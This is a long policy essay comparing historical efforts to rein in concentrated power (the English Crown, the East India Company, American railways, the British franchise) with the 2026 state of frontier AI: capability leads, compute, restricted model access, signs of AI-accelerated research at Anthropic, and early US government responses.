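The ease of copying AI models does not clearly favor either side. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied and run on as many computers as the thief has. Openly releasing a model also has no close nuclear parallel. These differences make it harder to limit AI to a few approved owners, whether through a world authority or a piecemeal treaty. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restriction, but it also supports settling who may release a dangerous model before anyone does. Inspection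 is also riskier than it is for nuclear weapons, because someone who can examine a model closely enough to know what it does may also be able to steal it.

The concentrated supply of advanced chips helps those who want a settlement, because a few governments could cut off anyone who refused to obey it. It could also support something much closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal Hatz describes, countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. But hidden chips are harder to detect than uranium because they do not give off radiation. Relying on scarcity is also risky. In the 1940s America secretly tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949.

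AI also has no equivalent of a test explosion. In 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and Truman announced it within weeks. A company or an army could train a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, which helped make radical proposals respectable in 1946. Without such a shock, governments seem less likely to agree on a settlement soon, which supports the gradualists' prediction. But it is a problem for their method, because small corrections depend on noticing when something has gone wrong.

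The last difference is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to repeat the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once America and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. A country that can survive an attack and still retaliate gains little from its ten-thousandth warhead, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. If they are right, the leading countries may never reach a level at which both are content to stop. That strengthens the case for agreeing on limits early, but it also makes it harder to see why the country in the lead would accept them.

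## How earlier concentrated power was brought under control

The American government already had the atomic bomb in 1946, so nobody had to take it from a private owner. Struggles over power are usually harder because whoever holds it wants to keep it. England's kings, the East India Company, America's railway companies and Britain's landowners all lost power they had once used largely as they pleased. Their histories show how outsiders achieved this and how long it took, which is some guide to whether anyone could do the same to the people who control AI.

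### The English Crown

In the early seventeenth century, England's kings could make rules by proclamation, dismiss judges who ruled against them and find ways to raise money without Parliament. They were nearly always short of cash. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for a year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and his lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1640 his son Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

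*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) treats unchecked royal power as a commitment problem. Lenders would not believe a king's promises if he could change any deal afterwards.

Parliament's first attempts to restrain the Crown did not last. In 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse judgments against the king. It then fought Charles I, executed him and abolished the monarchy, but the republic failed and the Stuart family returned in 1660. Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672. The Crown also rewrote town charters to keep its opponents out of the Commons. In the mid-1680s the towns with new charters elected 104 members, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep the future James II off the throne.

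By 1688, James II, a Catholic, had alienated the Tories who supported the monarchy. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, considers their defection decisive. When William of Orange landed with a Dutch army that year, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife, Mary, and passed a Bill of Rights that limited royal power.

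Final authority now belonged to the monarch and Parliament together. The king needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and Parliament could audit his spending. North and Weingast argue that the bargain needed no outside enforcer. The king knew that Parliament had removed two of his predecessors, and it gave him enough money to fight France as long as he cooperated. The Bank of England, which lenders formed in 1694, added a private check. A government that defaulted on its old loans from the Bank would have had trouble using a new one.

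Their main evidence is that lenders offered the government far more money and charged less interest. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from under 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. Interest on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

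Later research complicates this story. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that returns on farmland stayed stable through the civil war and the revolution, which would be surprising if landowners had feared losing their property. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than countries that protected property less. Rates had already been falling before the revolution. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) reports that they fell by 3.5 percentage points in London over the century, in parallel with rates in Amsterdam.

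Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, denies that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 was a turning point. He examined more than fifty series of social and economic data and found nothing special about the years that followed. He also read the main constitutional laws clause by clause and found that the clauses either repeated what was already effective law or did not survive. On this gradualist account, the laws mostly summarised decades of trial and error.

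Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers the point about interest rates well. Lenders who distrust a king tend to lend him less rather than charge him more, because a higher rate would make default more tempting. The amount he can borrow is therefore better evidence of their trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but owed £29.6 million of it by 1715. War explains some of the borrowing, but Parliament authorised loans worth 46 per cent of royal income even in the peaceful years 1699 and 1700, compared with about 5 per cent before the revolution.

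Cox also thinks North and Weingast picked the wrong reforms. What mattered most, in his view, was that Parliament stopped granting taxes for life. William got the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. Cox measures the strength of this threat as

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where T is the yearly income that Parliament could end, P is the monarch's permanent income, n is the number of years before the grant runs out and r is the rate at which the monarch discounts the future. About 76 per cent of William and Mary's income could end within a year, so with a discount rate of 10 per cent the threat was worth 69 per cent of their income. For James II it was worth 7 per cent, because he had most of his revenue for life.

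English law had given Parliament control of taxation by 1660, and granting revenue for short periods gave it regular chances to use that control. William accepted Parliament's veto over new public debt only in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, similarly emphasise a change in the balance of power more than any rewriting of the rules, though they give much of the credit to Whig ministers with a programme of economic modernisation.

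Hall, who wants AI companies to accept self-enforcing limits, takes 1688 as his model. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* he suggests that a company under real outside control might win more trust and attract better researchers, much as England outcompeted its rivals. Sussman and Yafeh's findings are discouraging, since England waited about forty years for lenders to offer it low rates, and few companies can wait that long. Cox's account suggests a more practical approach, in which an AI company would find it harder to break its promises because it depended on outsiders for something essential, such as computing power, which they supplied only a year at a time.

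Charles I also had no standing army. North and Weingast think the opposition to him would probably have failed if he had had one to crush the first uprising. Parliament learned from this, and after 1688 it made keeping an army in peacetime without its consent illegal. A ruler with robot soldiers would have a force able to crush an early uprising.

### The East India Company

The East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, is the closest historical match for a private firm with the powers of a state. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and its army was at times larger than Britain's.

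Britain tolerated the East India Company's army for decades, which counts against Noah Smith's claim that no state would put up with a private force of that kind. It could do so because the army was months away by sea, the directors lived in London under British law, and the Company kept needing things from Parliament.

In 1772 the East India Company was close to bankruptcy and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a council in Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India. The Act let the councillors outvote the governor-general, and three of the four opposed the first one, Warren Hastings, so the government of Bengal was often deadlocked. Later laws shrank the council and let the governor-general overrule it.

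In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed a more decisive bill, which would have handed the East India Company to commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents feared that Fox and his friends would control the Company's wealth and jobs, much as critics of nationalising AI fear giving its power to politicians. George III let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for the bill as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it.

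The milder India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the East India Company's political and military decisions, and left trade and most appointments to the directors. This was layering, since Parliament put a public authority on top of the Company without replacing it. Formally, the British government had final authority over war and taxes in India. But a letter took about six months to arrive, and ambitious governors-general conquered territory before explaining their actions to London. Inspectors of AI companies could face a similar problem if models changed faster than inspectors could report on them.

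Parliament renewed the Company's charter for twenty years at a time, and each renewal gave its rivals a chance to challenge its privileges. In 1813, under pressure from merchants, Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, apart from tea. In 1833 it stopped the Company from trading altogether. The Company went on governing India on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend from Indian taxes.

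In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Both sides committed massacres, and the British suppressed the revolt with great brutality. In August 1858, 85 years after the first Regulating Act, Parliament transferred the Company's powers and army to the Crown and put a cabinet minister in charge of India.

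Gradualists can point out that the final transfer was easy. The Company protested, but it had long since lost its trade and independence and could not resist. The earlier Acts had brought it under control in London, but they did far less for India, because the people who could ask Parliament for corrections were mostly British merchants, shareholders and politicians. Indians had no votes there, and many of their grievances went unanswered until the revolt. Small corrections tend to fix the mistakes that hurt people who can complain effectively, which should worry anyone who relies on them to protect people without much political power from AI.

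The settlement of 1858 transferred power over India from the East India Company to the British state, but it too left Indians without final authority over their own government. They gained that authority in 1947.

### American railways

In the 1880s a railway company could ruin an American town by changing its rates. Farmers served by only one railway paid whatever it charged, while large shippers such as Standard Oil got secret rebates. Several Midwestern states had capped rates in the 1870s, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders.

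Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. It required railways to keep their charges "reasonable and just", banned rebates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the rules. The railways fought the Commission in court and usually won. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the Commission could reject a rate as unreasonable but could not set a new one. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Commission set maximum rates, and companies had to obey unless they persuaded a court to stop the order.

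The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that many railway executives had wanted federal regulation because it would protect them from price wars and harsher state laws. Other historians dispute how common this view was. But if Kolko was even partly right, AI companies' requests for regulation are weak evidence that they expect it to restrain them.

The sharpest break in this history came from a war and had little to do with a dispute over who was in charge. In late 1917, trains carrying supplies for Europe clogged the eastern ports and rail yards. The railway companies struggled to clear the backlog, partly because competition law discouraged them from pooling their traffic. President Wilson took control of the railways that December. The government ran them as one system and compensated the owners based on their recent profits.

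Congress meant federal control of the railways to be temporary, and a 1918 law required the government to return them within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran them for Wilson, asked for five more years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both. The companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months. Congress also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set minimum rates and to approve or reject mergers and new share issues.

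The return of the railways shows that a government can take over an essential industry and give it back on time, even when the official in charge wants to keep it. This was easier than it might be for AI, partly because the railway companies still existed, with their own shareholders and property, whereas breaking up a merged AI project would require rebuilding the competing companies. Also, nobody thought that running the railways for two years would make McAdoo strong enough to ignore Congress.

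Congress gained clear authority over the railways 33 years after its first Act, but the rules were not hard to undo. By the 1970s many people blamed rigid regulation for helping to bankrupt large railways. Congress deregulated most rates in 1980 and abolished the Commission in 1995.

### The British franchise

Before 1832, landowners controlled much of the House of Commons. Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, had two members of Parliament, while Manchester had none. Parliament then widened the vote in five steps.

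| Year | Who gained the vote |
|---|---|
| 1832 | Mostly middle-class men, after which about one man in five could vote in England and Wales |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns |
| 1884 | Many farm workers and miners |
| 1918 | Nearly all men from 21 and most women from 30 |
| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men |

Britain's political system survived the reform of Parliament, although it nearly broke down in 1831 and 1832. The Lords rejected the first reform bill that passed the Commons, and crowds burned much of central Bristol. The Lords gave way in 1832, only after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. By 1928, 96 years later, nearly every adult could vote in elections to the Commons, and the Lords could only delay most bills.

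Acemoglu and Robinson argue, as in their model of revolt, that elites shared the vote to prevent a revolution. The best test of this explanation uses the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm workers burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They concluded that voters who had seen the violence up close were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. In Democratic Audit, they and two colleagues report that credible threats of revolution have led to reform in Africa too.

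The English result is disputed. Riots may have broken out in places that already favoured reform, so Aidt and Franck also used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the riots. It made the estimated effect two to five times larger. A critic who reanalysed the data attributed the increase to the assumption that riots affected voters in much the same way everywhere, and found no good evidence that the riots got the bill passed.

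Fear of revolution was only one motive for reform. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) examined the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reformers won by one vote. They tested the threat of revolution, public opinion and political advantage as explanations, and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, they found only limited support for the popular theory that economic modernisation brings democracy.

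The later steps fit the revolt theory less well. The Chartists, a mass movement for votes for all men, presented a petition with more than three million signatures in 1842, and Parliament refused to consider their demands. It refused again in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe. The next extension came in 1867, after some disorder in London, but the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli also wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. In 1918 Parliament had to act partly because millions of soldiers had lost their votes by being away from home. The state needed those men and the women in its munitions factories, which gave them a claim to the vote that did not depend on threats.

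Each reform also helped to bring about the next, because politicians had to compete for the new voters. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports incremental adaptation. But it worked only because, for nearly a century, the people still waiting for the vote could strike, riot, campaign and be useful. If they had lost that ability after 1884, about four in ten men and all women might have remained without a vote in national elections. A gradual sharing of control over AI could likewise stall if people lost their leverage before it was complete.

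### How much four successes can prove

Either side of the argument about AI can claim each of these cases by choosing where to start the clock.

| Case | As a quick settlement | As gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| English Crown | 13 months, from William's landing to the Bill of Rights | 48 years, from the abolition of the Star Chamber |
| East India Company | 15 months, from the mutiny to the Act that began Crown rule | 85 years, from the Regulating Act |
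| American railways | 26 months of federal control | 33 years, from the Interstate Commerce Act |
| British franchise | 15 months, from the first Reform Bill to the 1832 Act | 96 years, to equal votes for women |

The quick changes look like the jumps that punctuated equilibrium predicts. They would have been much harder without the slow work before them, and in three of the four cases slow work also followed.

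A more serious problem is that somebody brought the power under control in all four cases. Histories of successful reform are easy to find because the winners' institutions still exist and people want to know where they came from. North and Weingast admit that their account has "strong elements of 'Whig' history", since it concentrates on the problems the winners wanted to solve.

Failed attempts to control concentrated power are easy to find. Koyama notes that medieval Spain and Hungary had agreements resembling Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king. In Spain, the checks on the monarchy gradually weakened. Cox points out that absolutist kings on the Continent broke the power of their parliaments and took direct control of taxes. Someone who studied only those countries might conclude that representative bodies usually lose to monarchs.

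The choice of historical case can also determine the remedy in advance. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform, and apply the existing rules for it. Historical comparisons carry the same risk. Someone who compares OpenAI to a railway will probably want a commission to regulate it, and someone who compares it to the East India Company will want the state to take it over.

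Some technologies never produce a settlement. Researchers published the basic idea behind modern public-key encryption in 1976, and billions of people now use encryption every day, but companies and governments still disagree about who may read encrypted messages. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way in, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply. In 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest protection from British customers in response.

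Leaving out technologies that did not lead to a decisive settlement can make a cause appear where there is none. Suppose 100 technologies alarmed governments and ten of them led to a settlement. If eight of those ten went through a crisis first, and 72 of the other 90 also went through one, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, and a crisis made a settlement no more likely. Looking only at the ten would make it seem that crises produce settlements.

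A fair sample would have to start from the technologies and companies that people at the time feared might escape control. Researchers could search for all of them in parliamentary debates and newspapers from chosen decades in many countries, then follow each one, including those that faded away, spread harmlessly or captured the government. They would also need to decide beforehand what counts as a settlement and when each case begins. Otherwise, one study could classify the events of 1688 as a revolution and another could treat them as the end of a long evolution.

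## Is AI power concentrating or spreading?

Power over AI is hard to count, and the usual measures of it conflict. The East India Company's power was easier to gauge in 1772, when anyone in London could find out roughly how many soldiers it had. For AI to force a settlement, the same few people or organizations would probably have to hold five things: capability (how good the best models are), compute, the money to keep buying compute, access (a say over who may use the best models), and the means to use all of this to coerce others. A company could have excellent models and a lot of money and still be unable to force a county sheriff to obey it.

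### A small group takes turns in the lead

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led in turn. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so a change in the leading model can look like power spreading even when the same company stays ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, which kept OpenAI ahead for more than six months. OpenAI also made five of the six models with the longest leads.

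Some of the leads were too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error. In its table for June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0. Either figure could be off by several points.

Other rankings also show a close race. The yearly AI Index from Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings based on which of two models' answers people prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work as they do in chess, so a gap of 22 points means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, but people would still prefer its answer to Anthropic's about 39 per cent of the time. Companies outside the top tier can also catch up. In September Artificial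 Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, ranked Meta third behind Anthropic and OpenAI, although Meta was not among the six companies in Stanford's top tier six months earlier.

So far, then, no company has the kind of lead that Ben Thompson's argument from force requires.

### How far behind everyone else is

The four-month average lag of open-weight models, which Epoch AI measured from January 2026 onward, suggests that a leader's advantage does not last long.

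Open-weight models look further behind when the same comparison is made in points instead of months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. The cyber figure matters more here because hacking is one of the most direct ways to use AI for coercion.

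A model some months behind the newest ones may be good enough for ordinary commercial work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. A customer who can switch to one of them has some protection against Anthropic's prices, but would be less safe from an attacker with Anthropic's newest model.

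The gap in capability can also grow while a follower stays the same number of months behind the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that we measure capability by the number of software flaws a model finds in a day. A follower four months behind has half the leader's capability if that capability doubles every four months, but only a sixteenth if it doubles every month.

| Leader's capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a follower four months behind | Over a follower seven months behind |
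|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

Finding 16 times as many flaws does not give an attacker 16 times as much power, because the benefit depends on how quickly the target fixes them. One flaw is enough to attack a hospital that never updates its software, but the extra ones might decide whether an attack succeeds against a bank that fixes flaws within hours.

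Most published estimates of the lag also compare models that outsiders can test. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models in the autumn of 2026 that were better than any public one. It had finished training one of them in July. If a company keeps its best model to itself for three months, a rival four months behind its public models is really seven months behind.

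### Chips and money

The case that AI power is concentrating is strongest for compute. Segal estimated that America had three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, and Anthropic alone has long-term commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for compute.

Training a leading model may also be taking a growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while world capacity roughly triples each year. If both trends continued, that share would grow by between a third and two-thirds every year, and fewer organisations could afford to train a leading model. This is uncertain because AI companies have published little about their training runs since 2024.

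Meanwhile, matching an old model keeps getting cheaper. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, released in 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's 2025 index. Gradualists are therefore right that AI is getting cheap, although leading the field is getting expensive, as their opponents say. Cheap AI spreads power only where last year's model is good enough, which it is for drafting a contract but perhaps not for defending a power station against an attacker using this year's model.

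The companies' spending also makes them dependent on investors and local communities. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of AI companies' spending, and can stop. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies that need a county's permission to build a data centre do not yet have much coercive power, even if they have ordered many chips.

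### Who may use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it had already given the model to selected partners so that they could fix flaws before the public had access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. OpenAI has likewise limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to selected users.

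A good reason for this is that defenders who get a model first can repair their software before attackers know what to look for. But the company decides who counts as a defender, and everyone else has to wait for the repairs. Governments also restrict access, so a user may need approval from both the company and a government. Such restricted access is a mild version of what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call exclusive access, one of the three routes to a coup they describe.

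The flaws disclosed in June are also about the best public evidence on coercion, but they are a poor measure of it because they show what AI can find when its users want to fix things. Armies and intelligence agencies do not publish how many flaws they have found and kept for later use, so the number that matters most to the argument from force is the hardest for outsiders to measure.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

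Whether these gaps stay manageable depends largely on recursive self-improvement, and the evidence on that changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic had been publishing signs that AI was doing more of its research. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Anthropic put the share at under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. It also compared Claude's research choices with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

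Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its staff.

In November METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the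 speed-up to AI. If that is right, Anthropic's progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without its AI's help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic changed its position and said in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company still does not think Mythos 5.2, its newest public model, meets the threshold by itself, but calls that assessment uncertain.

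The main weakness of METR's finding is that outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead.

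The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The steeper trend is clear only when internal models are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason at length before answering. An invention of that kind can speed up progress for a while without AI doing any research. METR thinks such a breakthrough may have started the recent speed-up at Anthropic but cannot explain why it has lasted.

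### Faster is not the same as self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding researchers and computers. It would only if each improvement in AI raised research productivity enough to make the next improvement at least as large.

By one estimate, AI progress can sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes research about 15 per cent more productive. Tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about seven points to the index. At that rate, seven points make research nearly three times as productive, which is roughly what it takes to triple efficiency again. If the return per point is smaller, the process slows down.

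The table is an illustration rather than a forecast, and applies their estimates to an initial gain of about seven points, with staff and compute fixed.

| Rise in research productivity per index point | Initial gain | Next gain | Third gain | Fourth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7.1 points | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 7.1 points | 8.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 |

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the return has been around 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared in early 2025. Claude has gained 16 points since then, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point, compounded. The engineers were probably exaggerating, so the true figure may be lower. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

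Newer answers from Anthropic's staff suggest that the return might now be near the threshold. People using the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. That doubling would put the return above 15 per cent a point only if the internal model were less than five index points better than Mythos 5.

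These were informal polls on Slack, though, and they are hard to square with METR's main result. If researchers really got 12 times as much done, one might expect the models to improve more than twice as fast. Perhaps people overrate how much AI helps them. Or perhaps progress depends on something that faster researchers can't supply, such as computers on which to run experiments. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that too. (Cunningham works at METR, so the two studies are not wholly independent.)

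If acceleration became self-sustaining at OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and all three sped up equally, none would pull ahead of the others, but they might all leave everybody else behind. METR examined only Anthropic. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so Anthropic is probably not the only company speeding up.

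### Power over the economy

So far, little of this has shown up in ordinary firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in America and several other rich countries, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. These forecasts imply a slight fall in employment at their firms, far too small to free rulers from needing workers.

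The survey fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is the slow stage of technological change. Anthropic's annual revenue of $65 billion is less than a thousandth of the world economy. Revenue understates AI's importance, since many people get far more value from a chatbot than they pay for it, but providing a useful product is different from controlling the people who use it.

The answers are weaker evidence about the future. Most of those three years came before the models that sped up Anthropic's research, and executives may notice a change only after their competitors have made it. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to advance rapidly first in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A company could then have overwhelming cyber abilities while most offices still looked much as they did in 2024, and people who track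 AI's power by its effect on productivity would be slow to notice.

### What would change the picture

Some measurements would help to decide between a forced settlement and gradual adaptation, particularly if they moved together.

| Measurement | Would favour a forced settlement | Would favour gradual adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best internal model anywhere and the best open-weight model | It grows in points, especially in cyber | It stays level or shrinks |
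| Speed of improvement at each leading company | One company doubles its pace again and the others don't | The companies keep pace with one another, or all slow down |
| Rise in research productivity per index point | Above 15 per cent for several models in a row | Around 9 per cent or lower |
| Share of the world's AI compute that the largest owner controls | It rises year after year | New suppliers and buyers reduce it |
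| Serious software flaws | Attackers use them faster than defenders can fix them | Defenders fix them first, and new ones become rarer |
| Productivity in ordinary firms | It jumps within a year or two | It rises slowly over a decade |

The second row matters most for predicting a settlement, because a company that sped up while its rivals did not could turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody could close. The last row matters least, because someone could gain the power to coerce others before productivity changed at all.

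AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest an easy way to look for bottlenecks: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

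## Are governments keeping up?

In 2026, US institutions tried to adapt to AI step by step. By early December, the Trump administration had issued orders, six companies had made promises at the White House, four states had adopted laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress had drafted several serious bills, none of which Congress had passed.

### What the White House did, and on what authority

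The administration began the year trying to stop states from regulating AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026) describes an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states". He was legally right, because a president can tell officials to sue a state but cannot cancel its laws.

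Officials grew more worried about AI in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the change in Washington "remarkable" because the administration had spent months dismissing the risks to national security.

On 12 June the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Unlike most of what followed, export controls rest on a statute. In 2018 Congress gave the executive broad authority over exports of sensitive technology, and officials have long treated showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Congress also exempted most of these decisions from public comment and ordinary court review. Officials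 can therefore act quickly, but a company has few ways to challenge an order it thinks is unreasonable.

Export law restricts what foreigners may have, but it does not let officials stop an American company from selling a model to Americans. Anthropic might therefore have kept its American customers throughout June if it had been able to verify its customers' nationality.

The reviews that models now go through before release have a weaker legal basis. They grew out of an executive order in June that called for standards on new releases. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had sent the companies a draft by 27 July but had not published it. An executive order binds federal agencies but can't by itself oblige a private company to hand over a model. The reviews are officially voluntary, though the administration seems to treat them as compulsory.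 *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. After June, any company tempted to refuse a review had to consider that officials might respond with export controls.

Six AI and chip companies signed the accord of 29 September, but it holds them only for as long as they consent. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, criticizes it as "voluntary and nonbinding". The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, so it might act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have kept its promises. A signatory could avoid this by announcing that it no longer intended to keep them.

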